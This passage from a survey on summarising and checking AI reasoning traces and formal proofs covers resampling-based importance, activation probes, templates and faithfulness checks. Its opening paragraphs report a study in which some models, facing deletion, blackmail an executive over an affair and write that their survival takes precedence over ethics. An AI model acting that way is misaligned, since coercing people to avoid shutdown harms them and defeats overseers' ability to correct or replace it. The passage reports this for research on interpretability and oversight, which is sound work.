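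They applied this to a test scenario in which an AI assistant at a fictional company reads in the company's emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant that afternoon. Some models respond by blackmailing him. Their traces include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," which look like a motive. Across four models, these statements disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence changed the outcome very little, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The original measure, which lets ideas return, had given all types of sentence roughly equal importance.

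A summary reporting that the model resorted to blackmail to save itself would therefore be faithful to the record, but this experiment gives little reason to think that those sentences led to the decision. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding rather than proof that self-preservation plays no part, since it could affect the model without appearing in these sentences. The recalculated measure may also be biased, because rollouts in which an idea never returns may differ from the rest in other ways.

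The same paper compared ways of inserting text. Many earlier experiments added a handwritten sentence to a trace and observed the answer. Macar and colleagues added sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, at points where the model was considering blackmail or exposing wrongdoing. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models' traces, or taken from the same model in a different context, and all three kinds had small effects on average. The researchers also resampled the model at the same point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning by itself. These sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

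One reason is that the model often ignored or quickly reversed text that didn't fit what it had been writing. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. So an idea may still matter even if a handwritten edit expressing it doesn't change the answer. However, resampling finds a suitable sentence only where the model was already capable of writing one, so the two methods don't test exactly the same thing.

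### Influence spread over many sentences

All these methods look for individual sentences with large effects, but sometimes there are none. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They wanted to find where in the trace the hint took effect, though researchers often use such hints to test whether written reasoning reflects the computation. For each of 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, they chose one trace in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint.

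They then moved the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and recorded the answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the trace. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have slightly biased many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had the hint.

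A list of the three most influential sentences couldn't explain such an answer. Each sentence would have a small score, and a reader could accept all of them without noticing that the trace as a whole was biased in one direction. An accurate summary would have to describe that bias, for example by reporting that the model rarely reconsidered its first idea. A summariser could find this only by comparing many traces, because a single trace doesn't show what the model left out.

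The paper does compare many traces in a study where a model decided whether to interview a job candidate. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version of a CV, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their average effect. Comments that the candidate was overqualified were among those that most increased the chance of rejection. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because earlier sentences had already determined the decision. A summariser that picked sentences by how well they predict the answer would choose that one first.

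### How few steps change the answer

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) criticise KL divergence as a measure of importance because it measures how far the answers shifted but not whether they moved towards the model's final answer. It also counts shifts among answers that don't matter. They instead use a step's advantage, which is the probability of reaching the final answer with the step minus the probability just before it. In the earlier example about vibration and balance, this is 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16.

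They estimated advantage from 50 rollouts per step, using small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1, with at least 95% confidence. Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps qualified, and the share was even lower in its long reasoning traces.

For many questions, the reasoning had little room to change the outcome. With long traces switched on, 61% of the smallest model's responses were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onwards, compared with 24% with long traces off. A summary that always names three decisive steps will therefore sometimes name steps that didn't determine the answer.

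Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern by measuring the probability of each answer after every step. The model typically moves from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the trace ends. Later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged, and stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. Like forcing answers, this method finds where an answer becomes stable but may miss the earlier sentence that made that answer possible. The point of commitment may also be less clear outside the tasks they studied. When JeaniceK and colleagues forced early verdicts in their legal cases, the model sometimes changed sides near the end.

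A step can also be necessary to an argument and still have zero advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it can always solve. The answer depends on each part of the expression, but if the model would work out a given part in every rollout, writing that part down doesn't change any probabilities. Likewise, if a model always infers imbalance from vibration and balance, that inference has zero advantage. A list of high-advantage steps can therefore omit most of the argument.

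Readers can't easily pick out the consequential steps. In one geometry solution, the model twice suspects a mistake. The first time, it considers the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer stays the same. The second time, it considers the coordinates of one point and finds a sign error, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues asked language models to find such steps by reading the trace, but the models did poorly. Models they trained for the task did better on traces with incorrect answers. Of the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5%, 55–60% were consequential, close to the best score the noisy data allowed. On traces with correct answers, the figure was only 8–16%, when about 72% was possible.

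Part of that gap may arise because the consequential step in an incorrect trace is often the one that states the answer, which is an easy clue for a program to learn. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about summarisers that choose important steps only by reading, because in a correct solution they are likely to choose steps that sound decisive.

### Predicting importance from activations

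Researchers have also tried to avoid resampling by using a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each word. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from these numbers. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which steps could be removed from a trace without losing the correct answer.

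To label the steps, they used a method close to the deletion algorithm for minimal premise sets. They took traces with correct answers to mathematics problems that the model could rarely solve without reasoning, and cut each trace off at the point where it first supported the answer. They also removed any step that gave the answer away by itself, such as "So the answer is -21." Then they tried removing the remaining steps, starting with those that seemed least influential. They kept a removal if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and would still plausibly write the shortened text.

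The surviving core contained between 18% and 31% of the steps, depending on the model and the set of problems. Unlike a set of logical premises, this core may not be minimal after one pass, since an extra sentence can lead a language model to a different answer. It also depends on the order of removal. Ordering the steps by a signal from inside the model left a smaller core than a random order in nine of ten comparisons. An order chosen by a strong language model that read the text left a larger core than the random order every time. (The random version had a small advantage, because it tried removing every step.)

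The probes distinguished important from removable steps with an accuracy of at least 80%, while a language model reading the text reached 60% at most. Guessing would give 50%, because the test used equal numbers of each type. In a real trace, where perhaps a quarter of the steps are important, a probe that is 80% accurate on both types would flag 350 of every 1,000 steps as important, and only 200 of those would be. The test also left out borderline steps.

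Because a step's activations depend only on the text so far, the probes work before the model has written the later steps that rely on it. A monitor could mark important steps as they appear. The probes worked about as well when Nikankin and colleagues fed one model's trace into a different model and used the second model's activations. The second model's activations come entirely from the text, so the text must contain the information about importance in some form, even if a language model asked to judge importance fails to extract it. This conflicts with the researchers' conclusion that activations contain information about importance that the text lacks.

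This is consistent with the poor results Du and colleagues got from models trained on text. A step can be impossible to remove and yet have no advantage, as with the logical expression. Finding a quarter of the steps in a balanced test is also much easier than finding one step in fifty.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) uses probes to predict importance scores based on resampling, the measure that most needs a less compute-intensive substitute. It reports that the predictions are reliable and take many orders of magnitude less compute. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues estimate how parts of a trace affect later parts from the probabilities the model gives to the text, without resampling or activations. The number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of parts. Any such shortcut has the limits of the measure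 it estimates, so even a perfect probe for counterfactual importance would give a low score to a step with a backup.

### Links in the text and links in the model

If the argument in a trace matched the influences inside the model, a summariser could use either one. Lee and colleagues tested whether they match, using traces from two 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics and science questions. They used attention suppression to hide each step and calculated how much this changed the probabilities of the words in each later step. They then checked whether the pairs of steps with the largest changes were the ones joined by an edge in their graphs.

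The scores predicted the edges better than chance, but no better than linking each step to the ones closest before it. The researchers also read 30 pairs with extremely high scores and no edge between them. The annotation was wrong in seven cases. In the other 23, the steps in the text were connected only indirectly or not at all.

This could mean that the model doesn't reason in the way its text suggests, but it could also be because suppression measures changes in wording, which depends heavily on whatever came just before. JeaniceK and colleagues found a strong link between two sentences 16 places apart, but both began "The prosecution says" and mentioned a threshold, so the model may just have been repeating a phrase. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare their graphs with resampling, so their result doesn't show whether the steps that change the answer are the ones the text presents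 as support.

A summary built from the text graph can present the trace's argument in order, with the premises each step cites. It can support the claim that the trace derives 19 bits from the decimal value, but not that this derivation produced the answer. A summary built from causal scores can support a claim about influence if it names the measure, but its sentences may not form an argument. For the problem about 66666, a designer could use both and keep them separate. The summary would give the calculation as the trace's argument, then add that, in resampling, the switch to decimal sharply raised the model's chance of answering correctly.

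## Turning the chosen steps into readable text

A pilot can't use a list of rule names and scores, so once a designer has chosen the premises and steps for an explanation, a program has to turn them into sentences. It can use fixed templates, have a language model fill in templates, or give the model the whole derivation and let it write freely. Freer writing tends to be more fluent, but it makes it harder to guarantee that the text matches the derivation.

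### Fixed templates

A template is a sentence with gaps. For the drone monitor, a designer could write one for each rule:

- R1: "[Drone] has high vibration and a low balance score, so it is out of balance."
- R2: "[Drone] is out of balance and in flight, so it should land."

The program goes through the log, looks up the template for each step and fills in the drone's name. Every sentence corresponds to a logged step, so the text is faithful to the record as long as each template states its rule correctly. As Moore and Paris warned, a template can go out of date if an engineer changes R1. The text is also stiff, and it mentions the imbalance twice. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes template systems as faithful by construction but inflexible, because somebody has to write templates for every new domain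 or kind of proof.

One way to save that work is to generate the sentences from the rules. Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2024) do this in *Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models and Ontological Reasoning*, using a glossary that describes each term in a company's database. In their example, a trader buys 0.3 units of an asset at $124 and later sells them at $147. One rule accepts the order because the market is open, a second values the position at 0.3 × 124 = $37.20, and a third calculates the profit as 0.3 × 147 − 37.20 = $6.90. A tool puts these steps into words, and a language model then smooths the wording, which can reintroduce errors. For example, the database also records that the market was closed at a time between the two trades, so a rewording that said it stayed open throughout would be wrong.

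Colombo, Baldazzi and colleagues (2025), in *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, analyse the rules before any run and identify a finite set of patterns in which they can combine. The drone monitor has two such patterns: R1 followed by R2, and R3 alone. A template for the first could be "[Drone] is flying with high vibration and a low balance score, which means it is out of balance and should land." The designer can word the whole chain at once, which avoids the repetition. According to Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues (2025), in *ProofTeller*, the templates in this system determine which steps appear, and a language model fills in the templates.

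Colombo and colleagues applied the method to financial rules from Italy's central bank. They guarantee that the explanations are correct and complete, whereas explanations that a language model writes by itself can omit critical information. They also report comparable quality, without sending confidential data to an outside provider. But if a bank has room for only one line, somebody has to cut the text, and the shortened version is no longer guaranteed to be complete.

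### How much a template helps a language model

*Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025) shows what templates contribute when a language model writes the text. The study used GPT-4.1 mini to put 1,242 steps of mathematical proofs into English. The proofs were written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Each step is a command, known as a tactic, that changes what has been established or what remains to be proved.

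Each tactic has hand-written templates. One template for rewriting a goal is "By using [theorems], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]." The model fills in the gaps and can consult a library of plain-English descriptions of Lean's theorems and definitions. The table gives the percentage of steps in each category. The few remaining steps still contained Lean code.

| Method | Correct | Wrong information | Too little information | Unnecessary content |
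|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and library | 89.05 | 5.15 | 1.50 | 3.87 |
| Templates only | 83.09 | 8.05 | 4.51 | 3.46 |
| Library only | 53.95 | 2.50 | 18.80 | 24.40 |
| Neither | 53.22 | 3.54 | 18.44 | 24.48 |

Templates raised the share of correct steps by 30 percentage points or more, but also roughly doubled the share with wrong information. Hattrori and colleagues explain that without a template, the model's output included fewer variables, assumptions and theorems, so there were fewer opportunities for error. The vaguer text produced without templates would therefore score better on a measure that counts only false statements.

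The library helped only when used with templates, probably because the model could copy the library's descriptions into the templates' blanks. One of the researchers judged every step and recorded only its most serious defect. The same team had decided what a good step should contain when they wrote the templates, so the grading may favour templates somewhat, but the difference in results is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

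### Free generation

A language model writing freely can connect steps, vary its sentences and add background that a reader needs. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a 2025 survey of such methods, finds that explanations from language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. They also depend heavily on the prompt and the model used.

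Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often such text contains errors when the source is a formal record. They worked with certificates, which are machine-checkable evidence that a system obeys or breaks a rule. A certificate might list the states that lead to a violation. Their own small network copies the names of states directly from the certificate and generates the English around them. A second network rebuilds the certificate from the text alone, and a program compares the result with the original. If the rebuilt certificate contains a fact that the original lacks, the explanation fails the soundness test.

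On 420 certificates from financial compliance, 90.0% of the small network's explanations passed. When four leading language models were tested in all 16 pairings of a writer with a rebuilder, the best pair passed 76.1%. Some of that pair's failures may be due to errors in rebuilding the certificate rather than in the writing. The small network passed only 61.7% in its best single configuration, so its lead depends on choosing among several ways of generating the text, in some cases using the same check that supplies the score. For a designer, generating several versions and checking them may help more than having one good writer.

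### What readers add for themselves

Any short explanation leaves premises out, and readers supply them. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026), a thesis on how people explain judgements in conversation, discusses the example "Let's walk along Walnut Street. It's shorter." The listener assumes that shorter routes are better, although the speaker never says so. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme.

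An explanation can safely omit a premise when the reader is likely to fill the gap with one that the system used. Suppose the drone monitor's message is "Vibration is high and the balance score is low, so land." The pilot fills in that the drone is flying and that these readings indicate imbalance. Both are among the monitor's premises, so the short message conveys nearly everything. If the message is only "Vibration is high, so land", the omission is misleading because the pilot will probably fill in a rule that the monitor doesn't have.

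Berman illustrates the danger with an imaginary bank that adds up the digits of an applicant's annual income and grants the loan if the total is even. An applicant who earns €31,000 gets the loan, because 3 + 1 = 4. The bank explains that it granted the loan "on the basis of your income". This is true, but the applicant will naturally conclude that the income was high enough, when the bank would have rejected the same applicant at €32,000. Someone who compared the explanation with the bank's record line by line would find nothing wrong with it.

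Sometimes readers can't supply the missing premise. Sweden's public employment service introduced a tool in 2020 that predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. The tool lists ten factors that influenced each assessment, such as the city where the person lives, but doesn't show how each one affected the result. Caseworkers told interviewers that they could not work out the reasons for a decision.

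For one class of statistical model, Berman proves that the reader's likely addition will be correct. In a generalised linear model, each factor has a fixed coefficient, and the prediction always rises or always falls as the factor increases. Berman's example predicts whether a patient will be satisfied with back surgery. If β is the coefficient for back pain, x is the patient's pain score and r is the score of a reference patient, such as an average one, then back pain contributes

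β(x − r)

to the difference between the two predictions. Suppose the program reports that the patient's "relatively mild back pain" supports a high chance of satisfaction. The pain is milder than the reference, so x − r is negative. The contribution is positive, so β must be negative too. A reader who infers that the model links milder pain to better results is right about every patient, whatever their other scores.

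The proof assumes that readers expect this kind of steady relationship, and it fails for models in which factors interact. Factors interact in R1, since vibration matters only when the balance score is low. The explanation "Vibration is high, so land" is therefore misleading, even though high vibration did support the warning.

Small choices of wording also affect what readers infer. A pain score of 4 is mild and favourable compared with an average of 6, but severe and unfavourable compared with an ideal patient's 1. If the score is 0, Berman's program writes "no back pain", because "relatively mild" would suggest that the patient had some. Berman also prefers "the model associates milder pain with success" to "patients with milder pain do better", because the claim about patients may not hold even if the model makes that association. When several factors are correlated, a coefficient can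 differ from the real pattern among patients.

There is little evidence that readers fill the gaps as expected. Three orthopaedic surgeons came to a workshop on the program and a fourth tried it separately. One volunteered the explanation he had drafted for a hypothetical patient, and it was consistent with the model. This shows that a specialist can interpret such text correctly, but not how often patients would.

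### Summarising a long proof from the inside out

Even school-level and undergraduate mathematics produces formal proofs with more detail than most people will read. Hattrori and colleagues' 1,242 steps come from 38 proofs, about 33 each. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) turns a short undergraduate proof, with 22 dependencies between its statements, into machine-checked Lean. Putting every step into words would give a reader all this detail without conveying the argument.

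Hattrori and colleagues therefore follow the structure of the proof when they shorten it:

1. Put each step into a sentence, using the templates.
2. Arrange the sentences in a tree. If some steps prove an intermediate result, place them under the step that introduces it.
3. Have a language model summarise the lowest groups first.
4. Use those summaries when summarising the level above, and continue until one text covers the whole proof.

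One example is the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. If a = r + r and b = s + s, the main step is to show that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s). In Lean, this takes three rewriting commands, which rearrange the terms and substitute the definitions of a and b. The model first reduces these commands to a short argument for the equation, then writes the full proof with the equation as a single step.

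The researchers tested the method on 17 proofs from a calculus textbook, which they had translated into Lean by hand. For each, they listed the key points in the textbook's proof, 108 in all. A point scored 1 if the summary captured it fully and ½ if partly.

| Method | Full | Partial | Missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level by level | 87 | 11 | 10 | 0.857 |
| All steps at once | 85 | 10 | 13 | 0.833 |

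These scores are too close to establish much, but the summaries differed more in their errors. Four of the 17 summaries written in one pass added reasoning that was not in the proof or had substantial logical inconsistencies. The researchers found no such problems in the summaries written level by level. For example, one proof establishes that the greatest lower bound of the positive numbers is 0 by showing first that it is at least 0 and then that it is at most 0. The one-pass summary refers to the first half as a "prior conclusion" without having stated it.

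Hattrori and colleagues suggest that shorter inputs make the model less likely to lose track. They also used the method to produce a readable version of an existing Lean proof that there are infinitely many primes, but they didn't score that version.

Simple proofs have few levels, so they go through few rounds of summarising and keep trivial details. For example, the level-by-level summary of the theorem about 0 includes the fact that positive numbers exist, since 1 is positive, which the textbook omits. Extending the method is also slow, because each tactic needs its own templates and examples.

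### Linking the text to formal steps

A summary hides details that some readers will want back. Kambhamettu and colleagues keep the written proof on the screen and connect it to a formal version, so that readers can open up the steps they don't follow. Their system starts from a written proof and works in four stages:

1. A coding agent writes a Lean version that follows the order of the written proof, names each intermediate statement and keeps the same variable names.
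2. A language model links parts of the Lean proof to the matching steps and phrases in the text.
3. The system compares what Lean has established before and after each command. From the differences, it works out which earlier statements each new one depends on.
4. Lean runs the proof on a number that the reader picks, and the system inserts the results into sentence templates.

One of their theorems is that x² − 1 is never prime if x is greater than 2. A reader who picks x = 5 sees each step worked out with x² − 1 = 24. If the reader picks x = 2, the value is 3, which is prime, and the interface marks the steps that no longer hold. Clicking on a statement shows the earlier steps it relies on and the later steps that use it. In the drone example, clicking on "out of balance" would show vibration and balance as earlier steps and the warning as a later one, much as HOW and WHY did in MYCIN.

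Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of proofs with this system and another pair with plain text and a chatbot, then answered questions from memory. An instructor who didn't know which method they had used compared their descriptions of the proofs and preferred those written after using the system in 77.5% of comparisons for one task and 90.0% for the other. On other questions about the proofs, the students averaged 2.59 out of 3 for correctness with the system and 1.67 with the chatbot.

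However, there was no significant difference when students had to put scrambled steps back in order. They placed 59.0% of the steps correctly after using the system and 63.9% after using the chatbot. The study also can't separate the effect of the links between steps from that of quick access to examples, which could account for much of the system's advantage. Students looked at an average of 10.8 worked examples in the system but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions.

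The links can be wrong. In the proof with 22 dependencies, the system recovered 19. For the theorem that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 when n is odd, the written proof factors the expression into (n + 1)(n − 1), but the Lean proof replaces n with 2k + 1. Lean verified the theorem with a different argument, so its check is not evidence that the written steps are valid. Kambhamettu and colleagues consider a wrong worked example the worst kind of failure, because the formal proof behind it may make readers trust it too much.

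Another system, *LeanSide* (2026), which checks proofs that people write in ordinary language, shows that translating prose into Lean is still unreliable. Of 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct, it marked 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete. Programs that start from a formal record avoid this matching problem because they can attach each sentence to its step as they write it.

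### Leaving the whole job to a language model

*ProofTeller* tests whether a language model can choose the important steps as well as word them. Jobanputra and colleagues took 150 proofs from automated reasoners, 50 each about biology, recipes and drones. The sizes ranged from 4 to 100 statements. Since the proofs were already correct, the models only had to interpret and communicate them. There were three tasks:

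1. Pick up to three steps that contribute most to the conclusion.
2. Summarise the proof.
3. Write a message of at most 15–20 words for a particular reader: a 10th-grade student for biology, a 6th-grade student for recipes and a pilot for drones.

Two graduate students did the same tasks without AI tools. They practised on ten proofs from each domain, revised their answers after feedback from an expert, and divided the remaining 120 proofs between them.

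In one of the drone proofs, a propeller has come off and the drone is unbalanced, so it is at risk of damage, which triggers a general warning. Two more steps assign the warning level 5 and establish that it applies now. The human-written message was "Warning! Propeller p1 has detached and drone d is unbalanced!" One small model instead wrote that a damage warning had triggered a warning of level 5, copying the internal names of the statements and never mentioning the propeller.

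To measure where people and models looked, the researchers calculated the depth of each chosen step. The depth d(v) of a step v is the length of the longest path from the final conclusion back to v. Dividing by the greatest depth in the proof puts it on a scale from 0 at the conclusion to 1 at the deepest premises:

d̂(v) = d(v) / max d(u)

where u ranges over all the steps in the proof. If somebody picks k steps s₁, …, sₖ, the mean depth is

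(1/k) × [d̂(s₁) + … + d̂(sₖ)].

Suppose the drone monitor also has two final steps, one that sets a warning level and one that applies it to the present. The last step has depth 0, and the step that sets the level has depth 1. The step that uses R2 to derive the warning has depth 2, the step that uses R1 to derive imbalance has depth 3, and the vibration and balance readings have depth 4. Picking R1 and R2 gives a mean of (¾ + ½)/2 = 0.625, while picking the last two steps gives (0 + ¼)/2 = 0.125.

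Across all three domains, the steps people chose had a mean depth of about 0.4 and came from every part of the proof. Most models consistently chose steps nearer the conclusion. The gap was widest for drones, where the human mean was at least 0.5. In biology, people also tended to choose steps closer to the end.

Depth measures only where a step is, so a model could match the human average while choosing the wrong steps. The smallest model, SmolLM3-3B, came closest to the human mean overall but sometimes picked the final conclusion. In a stricter test of whether models chose the same steps as people, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.43. GPT-4o mini had both the lowest score, for drones, and the highest, for biology.

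Five people then rated the summaries and messages of four models alongside the human ones, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Writer | Summary: faithful | Summary: coverage | Summary: readable | Message: appropriate | Message: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.35 | 4.59 | 4.96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.00 | 4.60 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 4.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.62 | 4.44 |
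| Mistral 3.2 24B | 3.86 | 4.63 | 3.83 | 3.85 | 4.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 3.65 | 4.05 | 3.54 | 3.67 |

Under the guidelines, a summary with only minor paraphrasing scored 4 for faithfulness, and one with several weakly supported statements scored 3. So the typical model summary was mostly accurate, but every model did worse than people. The raters agreed closely on faithfulness and less on coverage.

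Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly wrote that two things were equivalent when the proof showed only that one was a type of the other. This is a serious logical error, because every propeller being a part doesn't mean that every part is a propeller. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the most faithful messages of any model, which seems partly due to how little they contained. One read just "Cell derivation from Mus musculus", the scientific name of the house mouse. Automatic scores based on similarity to the human texts did not reflect some of these problems and ranked Llama 3.1 8B among the best.

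### How far the ProofTeller results go

The finding about depth assumes that the human choices are correct, and for most of the proofs those are the choices of one student. The models were told to pick the steps that "contribute the most in deriving the final conclusion", which has no clear logical answer because the measures of contribution described earlier give every necessary step in a single proof the same score. If there are several proofs, those measures give higher scores to the steps that all of them share, which are often near the end. The students had expert feedback on what to look for, while the models got no examples for this task, so some of the gap may reflect different understandings of the question.

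For a pilot, though, the human choices are clearly better. Knowing the warning level doesn't help anybody find a loose propeller, and the students never chose a step about warning levels in any of the 50 drone proofs.

There is much less evidence that choosing late steps leads to worse messages. One expert rated messages for 20 drone cases in which a model had chosen steps near the conclusion. In one version, the model had access to its earlier answers when it wrote the message, and in the other it didn't.

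| Model | Earlier answers visible | Earlier answers hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 4.10 | 4.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.40 | 3.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.50 | 2.60 |

Jobanputra and colleagues conclude that the bias makes messages less appropriate for every model except Mistral. Three of the four models did score lower here than in the main ratings, but the main ratings covered all three domains and came from five raters. The expert did not rate a comparison group of drone cases in which the models had chosen deeper steps. If a bad choice of steps were making the messages worse, hiding that choice should help, but it raised the scores by at most 0.4. More likely, the models tend to focus on the end of the proof in both tasks, so correcting their list of steps might not be enough to correct the message.

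The nine models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and most are small. The proofs contained specialised symbols and rule names, so some errors may come from trouble with the notation, which stronger models may handle better. Rodriguez and colleagues' results suggest that leading models still made mistakes when describing formal records in 2026, but the task did not require them to choose the three most important steps. It is still unclear whether newer models favour the end of a proof.

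A designer can avoid part of the problem without a better model. The constraint-solver converter described earlier deletes steps about variables the user has never seen, and a similar filter could remove steps that only assign or update a warning level. The steps nearest the conclusion would then be about the damaged rotor and the imbalance, so the pilot would get useful information even from a model that favoured the end of the proof.

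## Checking a summary against the recorded reasoning

After a program writes an explanation, someone still has to check it against the record. The raters in the ProofTeller study scored each text for faithfulness. Unlike a score, checking the text one claim at a time shows which sentence is wrong or what is missing.

### A claim-by-claim check

A checker who has both the summary and the record can work as follows:

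1. Split the summary into separate claims, including any that its wording implies.
2. Match each claim to a premise or step in the record, and confirm that it has the same role there.
3. Take the premises that the summary names, add what the reader already knows, and test whether the conclusion follows.
4. Go through the steps that the summary leaves out and look for any that would change what the reader believes or does.

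Matching the summary's claims against the record shows whether the summary is faithful. The tests for sufficiency and omissions catch faithful summaries that give the reader too little information. The table applies the check to four explanations of the drone monitor's warning.

| Explanation | In the log? | Enough for the warning? | Important omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vibration and poor balance in flight meant imbalance" | Yes | Yes | None |
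| "The battery was hot in flight" | No | Yes, by R3 | The whole logged argument |
| "Vibration was high" | Yes | No | The low balance score |
| "A warning rule fired" | Yes | Trivially | Vibration and balance |

Every claim in the first explanation matches an entry in the log. A strict checker might object that the sentence makes flight sound like a condition for imbalance, when the monitor needed it only for R2. This makes no difference to a pilot, but an engineer testing a drone on a bench could wrongly conclude that the monitor detects imbalance only in flight.

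A checker who tested only for sufficiency would accept the battery explanation, which is sound but doesn't match anything in the log. The checker could also catch this mismatch by allowing only logged rules in the sufficiency test.

"Vibration was high" has the opposite fault. The reading is in the log, but it isn't enough for a warning, even for a pilot who knows that the drone is flying.

The explanation "A warning rule fired" matches the monitor's use of R2, and a warning rule firing is enough to produce a warning, but the explanation gives a pilot nothing to act on. A checker can catch empty explanations like this by asking whether they would still be true if the system had reached its conclusion another way. This one would, because a warning rule would also have fired if the monitor had used R3 instead.

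Checking for omissions is the hardest part to automate, because it requires predicting what the reader would do with the missing information. Rodriguez and colleagues' soundness test, for instance, checks for facts that an explanation adds to a certificate, so an explanation that left out most of the certificate could still pass.

### Grading summaries of a reasoning trace

Matching is less certain when the record is prose. In the trace about the base-16 number 66666, the model concludes early that the number has 20 bits and later rejects this. The summary sentence "The model found that the number has 20 bits" would match a sentence in the trace but misstate that sentence's role in the reasoning. A checker therefore has to read on from each matching sentence to see whether the model kept the idea.

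A language model can do this checking, although it can make mistakes too. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, used one to grade summaries on a large scale. They wanted to train models to compress their own reasoning as they go, so they needed good examples of compressed reasoning. They took 228,000 existing traces, divided each into blocks, and had a language model reduce every block to a short note, or "memento". The notes were supposed to keep everything that later reasoning might need, without adding derivations or correcting errors. A separate call to a language model then graded each note out of 10:

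| What the judge looked for | Points |
|---|---|
| Formulas copied exactly | 3 |
| Numerical values kept | 2 |
| Methods named | 2 |
| Checks included | 1 |
| No invented content | 1 |
| Result given first | 1 |

A note needed 8 points to pass. Only 28% of first drafts passed, and those that failed often lacked a formula or an intermediate value. The judge sent specific complaints back to the model that wrote the notes, and after two rounds 92% passed. Some of that improvement may come from the model adapting to this judge, since the same judge supplied both the feedback and the final score.

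The weights also suit training data better than explanations. An invented claim lowers a note's score by one point, so the note can still score 9 and pass. That may be tolerable in training data if most notes are accurate, but a single invented claim in an explanation can mislead a pilot. For explanations, a designer could use the same judge but reject any text with invented content, whatever its total score.

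### Why a summary that can replace the trace need not be faithful

Another way to test a summary is to replace the trace with it and see whether a model still reaches the same answer. This test needs no judge and is easy to repeat. It can show that a summary lacks something necessary, but an unfaithful summary can still pass.

In the drone example, suppose a second program knows the monitor's rules and has to decide whether to land using only a summary of the log. If the summary is "the battery was hot in flight", the program will decide to land, just as it would with the full log. That summary is a perfect replacement for the log, although it reports none of the steps the monitor took. The summary "vibration was high" fails the replacement test even though it is faithful.

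Kontonis and colleagues trained models to replace each block of reasoning with a note that summarises it. After writing the note, the model can no longer read the block and continues from its notes alone. In the training data, this shortens the average trace from about 10,900 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) to about 1,850. The loss in accuracy is small. One 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, compared with 75.2% when it kept its full reasoning. Across five groups of benchmarks, the average loss was 3.5 percentage points for this model and 6.3 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

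However, the model doesn't rely only on the wording of the notes. It also uses internal states that it computes for each note while the original block is still visible and keeps after the block is gone. When the researchers recomputed these states without the block, accuracy on the 2024 competition fell by 15 points. They also recovered information from the states that was missing from the notes. A person reading the notes therefore has less information than the model, and the model's good performance doesn't show that the notes are complete.

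Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, found that a replacement for a reasoning trace can preserve accuracy without coming from the trace. They used two question sets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, in which the answer depends on facts from several paragraphs. In one test, they replaced the model's trace with an extract of about the same length, made up of sentences that support the correct answer. Compared with using the full trace, accuracy was within 1.5 points on HotpotQA and 2.2 to 2.7 points higher on MuSiQue.

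The researchers chose these sentences using the datasets' own labels, which a summariser wouldn't normally have, so the result doesn't show that a program could produce such extracts in practice. But it shows that a text can serve the same purpose as the trace without reporting any of the model's reasoning. If the trace contained a false lead, the extract would omit it and help the model answer correctly, but an engineer looking for the cause of an error would need to see the false lead.

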